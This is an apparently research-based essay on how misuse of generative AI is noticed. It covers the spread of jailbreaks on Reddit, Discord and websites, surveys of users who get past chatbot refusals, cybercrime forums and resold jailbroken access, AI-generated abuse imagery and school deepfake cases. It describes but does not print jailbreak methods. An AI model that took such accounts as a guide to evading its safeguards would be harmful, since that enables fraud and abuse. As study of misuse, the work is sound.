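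Most jailbreak families first appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large family appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023 and took about a month to reach other forums and Discord. From September, websites supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks, and some families started there.

One family that began on Discord took much longer to spread beyond the platform, reaching websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Its users had asked one another not to post it in public, to avoid detection.

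All of these dates depend on where Shen and colleagues looked. They did not search Twitter directly, and they found fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022, although Inie and colleagues' interviewees were already trading jailbreaks on Twitter that month. If a family of jailbreaks began on Twitter, it took longer to reach the websites than Shen and colleagues' data suggest.

Later research gives only a partial picture. *PrompTrend* (2025), which describes an automated system for detecting new jailbreaks, attributes 42.9% of first sightings to Discord. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of more than two million chatbot conversations, still describes how jailbreaks originate and evolve as largely unexplored.

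Developers' responses are also hard to date. Shen and colleagues found that the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023 resisted most of the jailbreaks they tried, which suggested that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. One of the most effective jailbreaks had been online for more than 240 days. They reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations. They say that LMSYS, a model developer, acknowledged the report and that FlowGPT, a website that hosted many of the jailbreaks, investigated, but they don't mention a reply from OpenAI.

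### Ordinary users

Enthusiasts who post on forums are a small minority of the people who try to get around a refusal. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, a sample close to representative in age, sex and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and the final survey covered 906 of these regular users.

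Many people jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the word, so Grosse and Ebert first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task. They then asked those who had been refused whether they had tried to get the answer anyway, and 231, or around two-thirds, said they had. The paper variously gives their share of respondents as a fourth, 27% and 28%. This seems to be partly because the base varies, since 231 is 28% of the 834 people who answered the first question but about 25% of all 906. If the sample is typical, nearly one British adult in ten has tried to get past a refusal.

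About 32% of the men in the survey (168) and 16% of the women (60) had jailbroken a chatbot, a wider gap than the "slightly more men" that Grosse and Ebert mention. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were also more likely to have done it. But the researchers' statistical model, which combined sex, age, experience and other traits, could not reliably predict who would jailbreak.

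They also could not confirm earlier findings that early users of chatbots test their limits more. The newest and the longest-standing users both did so more often than those in between. This weakens the idea that a developer could find harmful uses by watching lead users, since the people who test a chatbot's limits may be new to it.

Their motives were almost evenly split. Exploring the chatbot's limits received 129 answers, entertainment 121 and getting specific information 120, and people could give more than one reason. The questionnaire originally offered only the last two motives, but volunteers who tested it suggested adding the first.

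The survey did not list harm as a possible motive, and a respondent who wanted specific information could have been a novelist or a scammer. One respondent mentioned a gory scene in a book, and another said that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour. Their figures also include failed attempts.

### A failed safeguard and a harmful use

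A jailbreak shows that a safeguard fails, but someone still has to use the result against a person before anyone is harmed.

In Shen and colleagues' tests, an attempt to get a prohibited answer could count as successful even if the answer was harmless. They took 13 kinds of request that OpenAI prohibited, had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each, and put the questions to six models with and without jailbreaks. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question. The categories included fraud and malware, but also legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations, so recommending a pension fund would count as a success even if the advice was good.

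One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees said it hardly matters if someone provokes a private chatbot into being rude and nobody else sees it, but it does matter when people trick a chatbot on social media into insulting others. He also described a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. He had explained its weakness to an acquaintance, who then got it to produce pictures of beheadings. That came close to a harmful use, because the site was public and meant for children.

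With the Swift images, a failed safeguard did predict real misuse. Anyone who saw the early posts on 4chan could have foreseen the harm, because once a sexual deepfake exists, its maker only has to post it.

Instructions are different because someone has to act on them to cause harm. Inie and colleagues' interviewees talked about getting models to produce drug recipes, ideas for crimes and methods of tax evasion. To harm anyone with a drug recipe, a person would also need the ingredients, some skill and the will to go through with it. Marchal and colleagues' count of misuse covers most of the period in which Shen and colleagues collected their 1,405 jailbreaks. It includes two real-world attacks on AI systems, which is surely an undercount, but most public jailbreaks evidently did not lead to harm that reporters noticed.

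Watching for jailbreaks would also miss the many misuses that rely on the tools' ordinary functions. For example, a scammer can ask a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank and send it to a pensioner without having to bypass any safeguard.

By 2026, some people were selling jailbreaks as a service. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, with five price levels and a page that anyone could find through Google. Researchers at ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. This is stronger evidence of danger than a forum post, since the seller expected criminals to pay, but it doesn't show that the service harmed anyone.

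Sometimes a jailbreak becomes known only after the misuse it might have helped people predict. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the security firm Mindgard showed in July 2026 that a jailbreak for ChatGPT also made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Users had begun using Grok to undress women in images on a huge scale more than six months earlier. The demonstration was useful for repairing the filter but came too late to warn anyone about that kind of abuse.

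A failed safeguard can have serious consequences even when nobody has shown that it caused harm. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for every customer. The government's letter gave no specific reason, according to Security Affairs, but Anthropic gathered from conversations that officials believed someone had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5.

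*The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, rather than from a hobbyist forum. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026). The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak might make possible, and the jailbreak alone was not enough to settle that question.

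### The closing of public venues

Many of the places where outsiders could watch jailbreakers have since closed. JailbreakChat stopped adding entries after May 2023. In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which by then had more than 229,000 users, about 17 times as many as in 2023. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that members got no warning. The only reason Reddit gave was a violation of Rule 8, which usually concerns interference with normal use of the site. Many members moved to Discord. GitHub was also removing jailbreak collections.

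X changed its terms at about the same time. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" from 15 January 2026 and made users responsible for their prompts and the results. This summary of the changes does not mention jailbreaking, but according to PiunikaWeb, the full terms explicitly forbid it when the aim is to override safety controls, and violators could lose their accounts.

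There is a reasonable case for closing such forums. A few people write jailbreaks and thousands can copy them, so a large public forum gives unskilled users jailbreaks they could not easily write themselves. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees heard this complaint early on, from a reader who said his published collection was turning jailbreaking into a new passion. A ban may also deter merely curious people who won't bother to look for a private server.

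Critics see the bans as a way to silence people. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* calls Reddit's decision a "power move", but this is an opinion about Reddit's motives and has little to do with safety. A better objection, which PiunikaWeb attributes to researchers, is that jailbreaking helps people understand a model's limits and make it safer. The early developers who learned from hobbyists' public collections support this view.

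The Discord family that stayed hidden for months can support either side. Its users' secrecy kept casual copyists from getting it, which is what a ban is supposed to achieve. But the secrecy also gave those users more than three months before anyone watching only Reddit and the websites could have known about it.

It is hard to say whether Reddit's ban protected anyone without a count of misuse before and after it. The benefit is probably small, because most people who try to get past a refusal do so out of curiosity or for fun, and committed criminals have other options, such as the chatbot that Markovic (2026) describes in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*.

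The loss of warning affects some groups more than others. The provider of a hosted model can still search its own logs for jailbreaks and pay outsiders to report them through a bug bounty. Reporters, academics and the developers of other models have no such access. Shen and colleagues found their six Discord servers by checking the 20 largest servers that matched "ChatGPT" in a public directory, so they would have missed any server that wasn't listed there.

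## Do criminals invent harmful uses or adopt existing ones?

People who live off crime have a stronger reason than hobbyists to exploit a new tool, and criminologists have long expected them to do it quickly. In *Designing out Crime from Products and Systems*, Clarke and Newman write that new products such as mobile phones and cash machines can create a "crime harvest", in which a manufacturer sells a product without considering how criminals might exploit it, crime rises, and protection comes later.

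Ekblom, in *Gearing Up Against Crime*, warns that protection added later never works as well as protection designed in from the start. He also describes a "legacy" of crime, which can last for years with products such as cars because people replace them slowly. Open-weight models have a similar problem, since users can keep the copies they have downloaded.

The crime harvest explains why misuse can come before protection, but not how one person's experiment becomes a common crime. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divide the growth of a crime into six stages. Suppose someone fills websites with worthless articles to earn advertising money. The preconditions are that advertisers pay for visits and that a chatbot can write articles. The barrier to entry is knowing how to set up a site that search engines will list. The path to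 scale is publishing hundreds of pages instead of ten, and the bottleneck is the editing each page needs to pass as human work. The scheme lasts only while defenders, such as Google's ranking staff, fail to stop it. Eventually the market saturates because too many similar sites compete for the same readers.

In a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the same researchers say cybercriminals are running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". No investor will pay for a gang's experiments, so the gang has to fund them from its profits. This suggests that most criminals will wait until somebody else has shown that a method makes money. If so, they would adopt generative tools slowly and selectively, rather than rush to exploit them as the crime harvest would lead one to expect.

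### How researchers searched the cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the most detailed test of these expectations. It uses CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. The forums cover hacking, stolen accounts, cheating in video games, romance scams and schemes for making easy money.

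The researchers searched board names, thread titles and posts for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from a description in ordinary language). If any post matched, they kept the whole thread. This produced 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025, 97,895 of them started since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Some threads presumably had nothing to do with AI, because the terms also included "model" and "prompt".

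Software first sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. None of the 11 ever had more than 100 new threads in a month. These counts are too low, because the software left many threads ungrouped, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They had picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model had picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted programming. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About a fifth of the model's choices were irrelevant. The model had also labelled each thread, for example as a case where AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, and nearly all of these labels were wrong. Its choices alone would have given a false picture, because they were largely long debates about programming and missed uses that were more common and appeared in the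 random threads.

Hughes and colleagues first released the study in March 2026 and later extended it to 10 July. The language model had selected 548 of the 575 threads they read for the extension. Their findings for 2026 therefore depend mostly on selection by a language model, which they had found misleading on its own.

### Where AI caught on

Forum members mostly used the same products as everyone else. They mentioned ChatGPT more than any other product, and from January 2026 many started using Claude for programming, as legitimate software companies were also doing. Much of the programming they described was for day jobs or harmless hobbies. People who could already program saved time, while beginners got stuck because they could not tell which part of the code had failed.

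AI also added little to the technical side of cybercrime. Members could already get ready-made attack programs from one another, cheaply or for free, so beginners didn't need to write their own. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that such work would make security analysts' jobs easy. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of members using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

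People who already made small amounts of money from large volumes of material adopted AI. Some filled websites with generated articles. Their advertising income had been falling since 2024, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. They responded by publishing even more. Others sold generated e-books or ran social media accounts with automated posts that looked more human than before. A few were trying to get chatbots to recommend their websites. Most of these schemes still took a lot of manual work, and some brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

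Romance fraud was another real use. Early in 2025 one member, who sold sexual content under an invented identity, described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally making live video calls with a faked face. But other members complained that customers had become suspicious of anything automated, and that some lonely people now preferred to talk to a chatbot. Several concluded that a real person's attention had become more valuable. This resembles the saturation that Anderson and colleagues describe, and it happened before most members had earned much from the new tools.

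Members also sold sexual deepfakes. In the second quarter of 2023, some months before the Issaquah case, one member offered to produce a nude picture of "any girl" for a dollar, or 90 pictures for $75. Hughes and colleagues suggest researchers could track such prices to see how well safeguards work, since people are less likely to pay for something a free tool will do. But prices would also depend on the number of sellers and the cost of computing, so a fall in price would not necessarily mean that safeguards had weakened.

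None of these uses seems to have begun on the cybercrime forums. Web spam, automated accounts and romance fraud are older than generative AI, and Reddit users had been making sexual deepfakes since 2017. Forum members adopted these uses and mainly added a way to charge for the results.

### The decline of "dark AI"

From early 2023, sellers on the forums advertised chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime. Hughes and colleagues call these products "dark AI". The best known was WormGPT. Security companies used the threat in their marketing, and the press covered it widely.

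Most of the forum discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Members who tried the products enjoyed seeing a chatbot discuss forbidden subjects, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had learned to hack from one or built a working tool with it. They think beginners also want company and a reputation among other hackers, which a chatbot cannot give them.

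In the second quarter of 2024, people who said they had developed one of these products complained about its press coverage. They wrote that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. An earlier study that Hughes and colleagues cite examined 212 such services and found only eight underlying systems, which also suggests that most sellers were repackaging other people's models.

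Discussion of dark AI has declined since early 2024. New products still appear, such as Kriminal.ai in 2026, but Hughes and colleagues saw little sign of members actively using those that remained. WormGPT is hard to use as evidence of when harmful uses began, because the alarm about it was much better documented than any harm it caused. A researcher who relied on news reports would conclude that beginners started hacking with AI in 2023, but at that time they were mostly asking for free trials.

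### Frustration with safeguards

As interest in dark AI fell, members turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they increasingly complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within a week or even a few days. In 2023, by contrast, at least one effective jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' collection had been online for months. Some members moved to open-weight models, which no provider could update to block jailbreaks, but found these slower and less capable. Jailbreaks still circulated in 2026, in more elaborate forms.

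Hughes and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that safeguards work. They argue on economic grounds that a scheme making a few cents per message cannot continue if its owner has to find a new jailbreak every week. They do not claim that safeguards stop a determined person.

The argument is plausible, but complaints are an imperfect measure. A member with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet, as some Discord users did, so the forums will hold more reports of failure than of success. But members complained much less in 2023, when they had the same reasons for secrecy, so something had probably become harder.

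A lack of discussion is also hard to interpret elsewhere in the study. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may show that the method had succeeded and no longer needed much talk. They treat the near-absence of talk about AI-written malware as a sign that it had not caught on. Both readings may be right, since members had at least shared successes with article writing before discussion of it declined. But a researcher could not tell from the volume of discussion alone which uses had failed and which had become routine.

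### Would the forums show more capable attackers?

Hughes and colleagues summarise their advice to governments and companies as "don't panic". The main evidence against this advice comes from outside the forums. Hughes and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic described cyber-espionage groups using its coding assistant to run common hacking tools on a larger scale, and a rebuttal based on a high failure rate. They also cite research in which police and security staff describe fraudsters using faked voices and video. Another study found that reports of cryptocurrency scams and abusive internet addresses increased after ChatGPT's release, although many other things changed in the same period.

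Claims about skilled attackers need some caution. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that victims and others describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, even ordinary ones, because they have incentives to do so. A company that has lost its customers' data, for example, looks less careless if its attackers seem highly skilled. Blaming AI could become another such excuse. However, Collier co-wrote this paper, the forum study and the six-stage account, so the three are not independent support for the view that most cybercrime is mundane.

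The CrimeBB forums would probably not reveal a capable group, such as a spy agency or a professional fraud gang. Researchers can read the forums because anyone can join them, and such a group has no reason to discuss its work there. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see invitation-only groups, and that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. They found that forum members were very interested in using deepfakes to defraud companies, but were mostly discussing news reports.

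Hughes and colleagues reply that useful techniques tend to spread. If AI had transformed hacking, they would expect someone to be selling tools, guides or services on the forums, as happened with earlier kinds of cybercrime. This is a good argument about techniques worth selling to thousands of customers, but it works less well for techniques that earn a group more if kept secret. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence about ordinary cybercriminals up to July 2026 and weak evidence about the most skilled ones. It can't show what criminals have done with models released since then.

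Even the attackers in the espionage case that Anthropic reported used existing tools, running them faster and against more targets. If that account is right, skilled attackers also adopted AI for something they already knew how to do.

### Early adoption by child sexual abuse offenders

Offenders who trade child sexual abuse material took up image models much faster. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, began monitoring AI in early 2023, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts saw the first AI-generated abuse images that spring, mostly through reports from the public. In June the IWF issued a public warning after confirming such images at seven web addresses.

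When analysts searched further, they found far more than the public reports had suggested. IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) describes long-standing dark web forums that had added sections for AI images that year. The dark web is the part of the internet that people reach through anonymity software. Analysts had already found an offender's written guide in March 2023, so some offenders must have been experimenting before then. If they began after Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022, the notice lag was at most about nine months.

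The hotline then counted 20,254 AI images posted to one of these forums in September 2023. Analysts set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts reviewed the remaining 11,108, averaging about 28 seconds per image, and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

Analysts found only about 15% of the 20,254 images to be criminal. The IWF also notes that it studied a single forum, where a few regular members had posted large batches. AI material made up a small part of such forums, and many members disliked it or had no interest in it. The IWF's public statement, *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023), warned that the images threatened to "overwhelm" the internet, a forecast that the September count could not test.

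### What the increase in videos means

The rise in AI-generated abuse videos also looks different when compared with the hotline's other counts. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined, so subtracting the 2025 figures gives the 2024 totals.

| Criminal AI material assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
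| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 |

Videos increased more than 260-fold, but IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* also reports that the combined total of images and videos rose by only about 14%. Still images fell by about a third. Analysts told the hotline that offenders seemed to have moved from images to videos when several open-weight video models came out in 2025. The figures are good evidence that offenders adopted these models within months of their release. They are weaker evidence of how much material exists because, as the IWF notes, its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports.

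### What offenders wrote in 2023

To study what offenders wrote to one another, researchers at Anglia Ruskin University searched a collection of dark web forums in January 2024 for posts from the previous year that mentioned AI (Davy, 2024, *AI-produced child sexual abuse material*). The search returned 19,951 results: 9,675 links, 9,238 posts, 1,021 threads and 17 user profiles. The researchers read a sample of these and called their analysis preliminary.

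The researchers found that the people making the images were not experts in computing or AI. They had taught themselves from material circulating on the forums, asked more experienced members for help and then encouraged others to start. Members admired the makers and called them "artists". Some makers had moved on to more extreme images as their skills improved.

The sample can't be used to estimate how common any of this was, and the 19,951 search results are not a count of offenders or images. But the hotline saw the same pattern of advice, requests and feedback on the forums it visited. The pattern also resembles the teaching that Medeiros and colleagues found on 4chan.

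### Why these offenders moved faster than other criminals

Beginners on the cybercrime forums also had chatbots and other members to learn from, and most made no progress. Anderson and colleagues' stages help to explain the difference. A fraudster who generates a convincing message still has to find a victim, keep the victim's trust and collect the money without being caught. Someone who wants an abuse image has nothing more to do once it is generated. The image, unlike a program, does not have to work reliably, and a failed attempt wastes only a little time.

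Safeguards were also a smaller obstacle for these offenders, who ran open-weight image models on their own machines. Cybercriminals wanted the best chatbots, which were hosted and refused many requests. The offenders also had forums where demand already existed and members were used to sharing, so a new technique could spread without anyone building a business around it.

Offenders who sexually exploit children also adopted existing tools, though they were more inventive than the web spammers. Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* connects the problem to open-source enthusiasts who were rapidly extending what public image models could do. Most of the technology came from people with no interest in abuse, and offenders adapted it to their own purposes. On one forum in December 2025, hotline analysts found 202 custom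 models, some of which imitated real children the analysts already knew to be abuse victims.

### Why hotline analysts noticed before developers

Developers of open-weight models had no logs that could have alerted them, and even providers of hosted models would have seen little of this group. According to IWF, members of some forums warned each other against hosted services because they feared a company could identify them, and some forums banned anyone who tried to use one. A provider that found few such requests in its logs could easily have concluded that the problem was small.

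The hotline also had legal powers that developers lacked. Viewing or keeping this material is a crime in many countries, so an employee of an AI company can't simply visit the forums to see how people are using its model. The IWF is one of very few hotlines allowed to search for the material as well as respond to reports. Its analysts had known many of these forums for years and could see when a new section appeared.

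Analysts also recognised the children. Some generated images looked so much like photographs that analysts identified them as fakes only because they knew the victim and knew the scene had never happened. A developer's image filter might have classified such a picture as abuse, but it could not have detected that the picture was AI-generated.

Members of the public reported the first sightings in 2023, and their reports were still important in 2025. That year they found companion chatbot sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could generate illegal images. They had reached the sites by clicking on ads on mainstream social media, so the platforms that sold the ads might have noticed the sites first.

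Hotline analysts cannot see everything either. The IWF has no remit to search encrypted chats or most sites that charge for access, so offenders may have used image models there before the spring of 2023. Analysts also record an image as AI-generated only when its source or the file's metadata indicates it, so they may have recorded some of the earliest examples as ordinary photographs.

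## How did sexual deepfakes come to light in schools?

By 2023, pupils could use nudify apps to make sexual deepfakes of their classmates without visiting a hobbyist forum. In the cases that later became public, other pupils usually knew before any adult did. How soon adults found out and what they did next varied widely.

### Issaquah, day by day

The case at Issaquah High School is unusually well documented because reporters obtained the police report. 404 Media's *‘What Was She Supposed to Report?’* reports that a boy told friends he had found an app for "naked AI" on TikTok. He opened it in his phone's web browser and showed them how to use it step by step. The original photographs came from the Instagram accounts of about seven girls. Pupils posted some of the resulting images on Snapchat, where messages disappear soon after people view them, and showed other images at the lunch table.

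According to Snoqualmie Valley Record's *Schools navigate the new world of explicit AI-generated images* (2024), staff heard rumours of the images on Wednesday, 18 October 2023. On Thursday an assistant principal interviewed the 14-year-old boy, who admitted making some of them. The school began contacting parents but kept its inquiry internal. On Friday a parent who had learned little from the school reported a sex offence to the police, and two more parents later did the same.

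On Monday the assistant principal told a detective that the police would need a search warrant to see the school's documents. When the detective asked why she had not reported the matter, she asked what she was supposed to report. She filed a report with child protective services on Tuesday afternoon, six days after staff learned of the matter. Detectives had by then told her twice that the law required her to file one.

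The district said its lawyers had advised that staff did not have to report fake images to the police, and state law did not mention such images at the time. But under the district's own procedure, staff were supposed to report suspected abuse without waiting to verify it. The school had also put one of the boy's targets, a staff member, in charge of its inquiry, according to 404 Media.

The police report shows that the images were first noticed no later than 18 October, 22 days before the date in the AI Incident Database. The pupils at the lunch table had seen them even earlier. The date of the first image is unknown, so the delay before anyone noticed the images is also unknown.

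### Westfield, Almendralejo and Lancaster

On the Friday when the Issaquah parent went to the police, staff at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had used an AI app to make nude images of girls in their year. *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections* (Hadero, 2023) reports that the boys had made the images in the summer and that the images had circulated among friends on Snapchat. The school says it told the police promptly, and the principal emailed families the same day. So for most of the lag, which lasted between one and four months, only pupils knew about the images.

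Dorota Mani, the mother of one of the Westfield girls, learned of the images from the school. She and her 14-year-old daughter then spoke publicly and lobbied for new laws, which is largely why the case became so well known.

In Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, sexual deepfakes of more than 20 girls came to light in September 2023, when girls told their mothers. The images had reportedly existed since the summer. One of the mothers, the gynaecologist Miriam Al Adib, posted a video about them on Instagram, where she already had a large following, and more families came forward. The children who made the images had used an app called ClothOff. In July 2024 a youth court gave 15 children a year's probation.

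In November 2023, Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, received a complaint through Safe2Say Something, the state's anonymous tipline, about AI-generated nude images of female students, according to WHYY's *AI photos showing girl students with nude bodies roil private school*. The accused boy denied everything. Some parents found out about the images roughly six months later, in May 2024.

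The images turned out to show nearly 50 girls. In December 2024 prosecutors charged two boys with 59 counts each, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The head of the school and the president of its board had resigned a month earlier, the day after parents sued. Prosecutors did not charge the school for failing to report the images, because they found a loophole in the state's reporting law.

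### South Korea

In South Korea, the abuse took place in Telegram chat groups that often targeted a single school or university. Members posted ordinary photographs of women and girls they knew and got sexual deepfakes in return. Women from Seoul National University complained to the police as early as 2021, but the police closed their cases without identifying a suspect. An activist who joined the groups under a false identity later helped find the men responsible, and the police announced arrests in May 2024.

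Ko Narin, a reporter at the newspaper *Hankyoreh*, then looked for similar groups elsewhere and published her findings that August. Within days, pupils were compiling lists of affected schools, which soon included more than 500 schools. A rumour was enough to get a school listed, so the lists are weak evidence about any one school. Police separately recorded 297 sexual deepfake offences in the first seven months of 2024, compared with 180 in all of 2023. In early September Telegram apologised to the South Korean authorities and removed 25 videos.

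In South Korea, the women who complained in 2021 had recognised the harm about three years before the country as a whole found out in August 2024.

### Thibodaux and Radnor

By 2025 many American states had passed laws against sexual deepfakes, and the earlier cases were widely known. Adults were still sometimes slow to believe the girls who reported the images.

Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) report for the Associated Press that at about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, three girls at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana, told the school counsellor that nude images of pupils were going round. The girls had heard about the images from boys but had not seen them. No pupil admitted anything, and a sheriff's deputy searched social media without success. The principal, who later told a disciplinary hearing that "kids lie a lot", still knew of no pictures at 2 p.m.

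About 15 minutes later, one of the girls got on the school bus and saw a boy showing the images to a friend. She hit him, others joined in, and the school removed her for more than ten weeks. The sheriff's department charged one boy three weeks after the fight and another in December. Investigators eventually found images of eight girls and two adults. The superintendent said that the school had followed its protocols and that the public had heard a one-sided story.

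At Radnor High School, near Philadelphia, boys told five girls on 2 December 2025 that a classmate had made sexual videos of them. In a Snapchat conversation that night, one boy wrote, "Nobody tell their parents", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026). The girls told their parents anyway, and the parents emailed the school the next morning. *Mom, they think I’m lying* (O'Halloran, 2026) reports that the state tipline also received two calls.

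The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities that day. The police told parents that the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis, but the app was gone from his phone and they found no videos on it. They did not demand records from the app or any social media company. On 16 January the district told families that a pupil had made classmates "appear to move and dance" and that the police had seen no evidence of anything inappropriate. A week later the police announced a harassment charge after an investigation into possible sexualised images of numerous minors.

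In an earlier case in the nearby Council Rock district, boys reported a classmate's images to their principal on 14 March 2025, and parents say the school waited five days to call the police. The police then obtained data from Snapchat, which led them to a second boy. Parents say there were 11 victims. The school in Radnor called the police sooner, but nobody has established what the boy there made or when he started.

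| Case | Who spoke up first, as far as is known | Where time passed |
|---|---|---|
| Issaquah, 2023 | Unknown | The school, two days before a parent told police |
| Westfield, 2023 | Girls at the school | Pupils who knew, one to four months |
| Almendralejo, 2023 | Girls, then a mother on Instagram | Pupils who knew, from summer to September |
| Lancaster, 2023 | An anonymous caller or writer | The school, about six months |
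| South Korea, 2024 | Women who complained in 2021 | The police and Telegram, about three years |
| Thibodaux, 2025 | Girls at the school | The school, a day; three weeks to the first charge |
| Radnor, 2025–26 | Boys, who told the girls | The police and district, seven weeks to a public charge |

Adults sometimes acted promptly. In February 2024, staff at Beverly Vista Middle School in California learned that five boys had made fake nudes of 16 girls. The staff told the police and wrote to parents, and the district later expelled the boys.

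### Where the tools came from

Pupils are not known to have built the tool in any of these cases. The first widely known nudify app, DeepNude, went on sale in June 2019. Its anonymous maker withdrew it the day after Motherboard wrote about it, but copies kept circulating. By 2020 a Telegram bot offered the same service, and the security company Sensity counted more than 100,000 women whose fake nudes the bot's users had shared publicly. Later operators could build on open-weight image models, which made the fakes more realistic.

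Others had recognised the danger before autumn 2023. Hadero notes that in June of that year the FBI warned that people had turned photographs of victims, including minors, into explicit images. Kristin Corrado, a state senator in New Jersey, had introduced a bill against fake pornography before staff at Westfield knew of any images there. "We just had a feeling that an incident was going to happen," she said.

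People noticed this abuse among children in schools because the boy who makes an image, the friends he shows it to and the girl it depicts see each other every day. At Radnor, according to one mother, the news reached most of the pupils in one night. By contrast, a woman whose face appears in a video on 4chan may never hear of it.

Large companies helped pupils find the apps. The Issaquah boy found his on TikTok. According to 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, the Radnor boy used Movely, which he got from Apple's App Store, and told friends he had spent $250 on it. *Digital Exploitation* (He and Billen, 2025) cites an estimate by Graphika that more than 100 nudify sites together get millions of visitors every month.

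Thorn, an American child safety group, asked young people who had made such images where they found the tools. *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025) reports that about 71% said social media and 53% said a search engine. Only 2% of the 1,200 people surveyed, about 24, said they had made any, so the percentages are too imprecise to rank the routes, but they fit what happened in Issaquah and Radnor.

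These companies are better placed than schools to spot a new app early, because they see the advertisement or store listing before pupils do. An app that animates photographs may look harmless in a store, but explicit advertisements are harder to excuse. In the week that the news site Indicator published a map of school cases, Meta was still running advertisements for a tool that promised to turn a woman's picture into a nude video, even though Indicator had already drawn attention to the tool several times.

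### How common it is

Indicator and *WIRED* compiled the map from press reports. By the spring of 2026 it listed 88 cases in 28 countries, affecting more than 640 pupils. Many of the reports gave no number of victims, so the pupil count is a minimum even for the cases on the map.

Surveys suggest a much larger problem, but they measure different things. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) surveyed pupils, teachers and parents for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) asked young people about their own experiences, and UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) draws on household surveys in 11 countries. The research institute RAND surveyed American principals, and *Students are using AI to mock and humiliate teachers* (2026) appears to give its figures. Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers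 report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* reports a poll of teachers in England by the survey service Teacher Tapp.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, July–August 2024 | 1,316 pupils aged about 14 to 18 | 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone from their school in 2023–24 |
| CDT, July–August 2024 | 1,006 teachers | 11% had heard of one |
| Thorn, September–October 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | 6% of those aged 13 to 17 had been targets |
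| RAND | American principals | 13% had dealt with bullying that involved a deepfake of any kind |
| UNICEF, published February 2026 | About 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each country | In some countries, 1 in 25 had been targets in the past year |
| Teacher Tapp, 2026 | Secondary teachers in England | 23% knew of a pupil who had made a sexual image or video of another |

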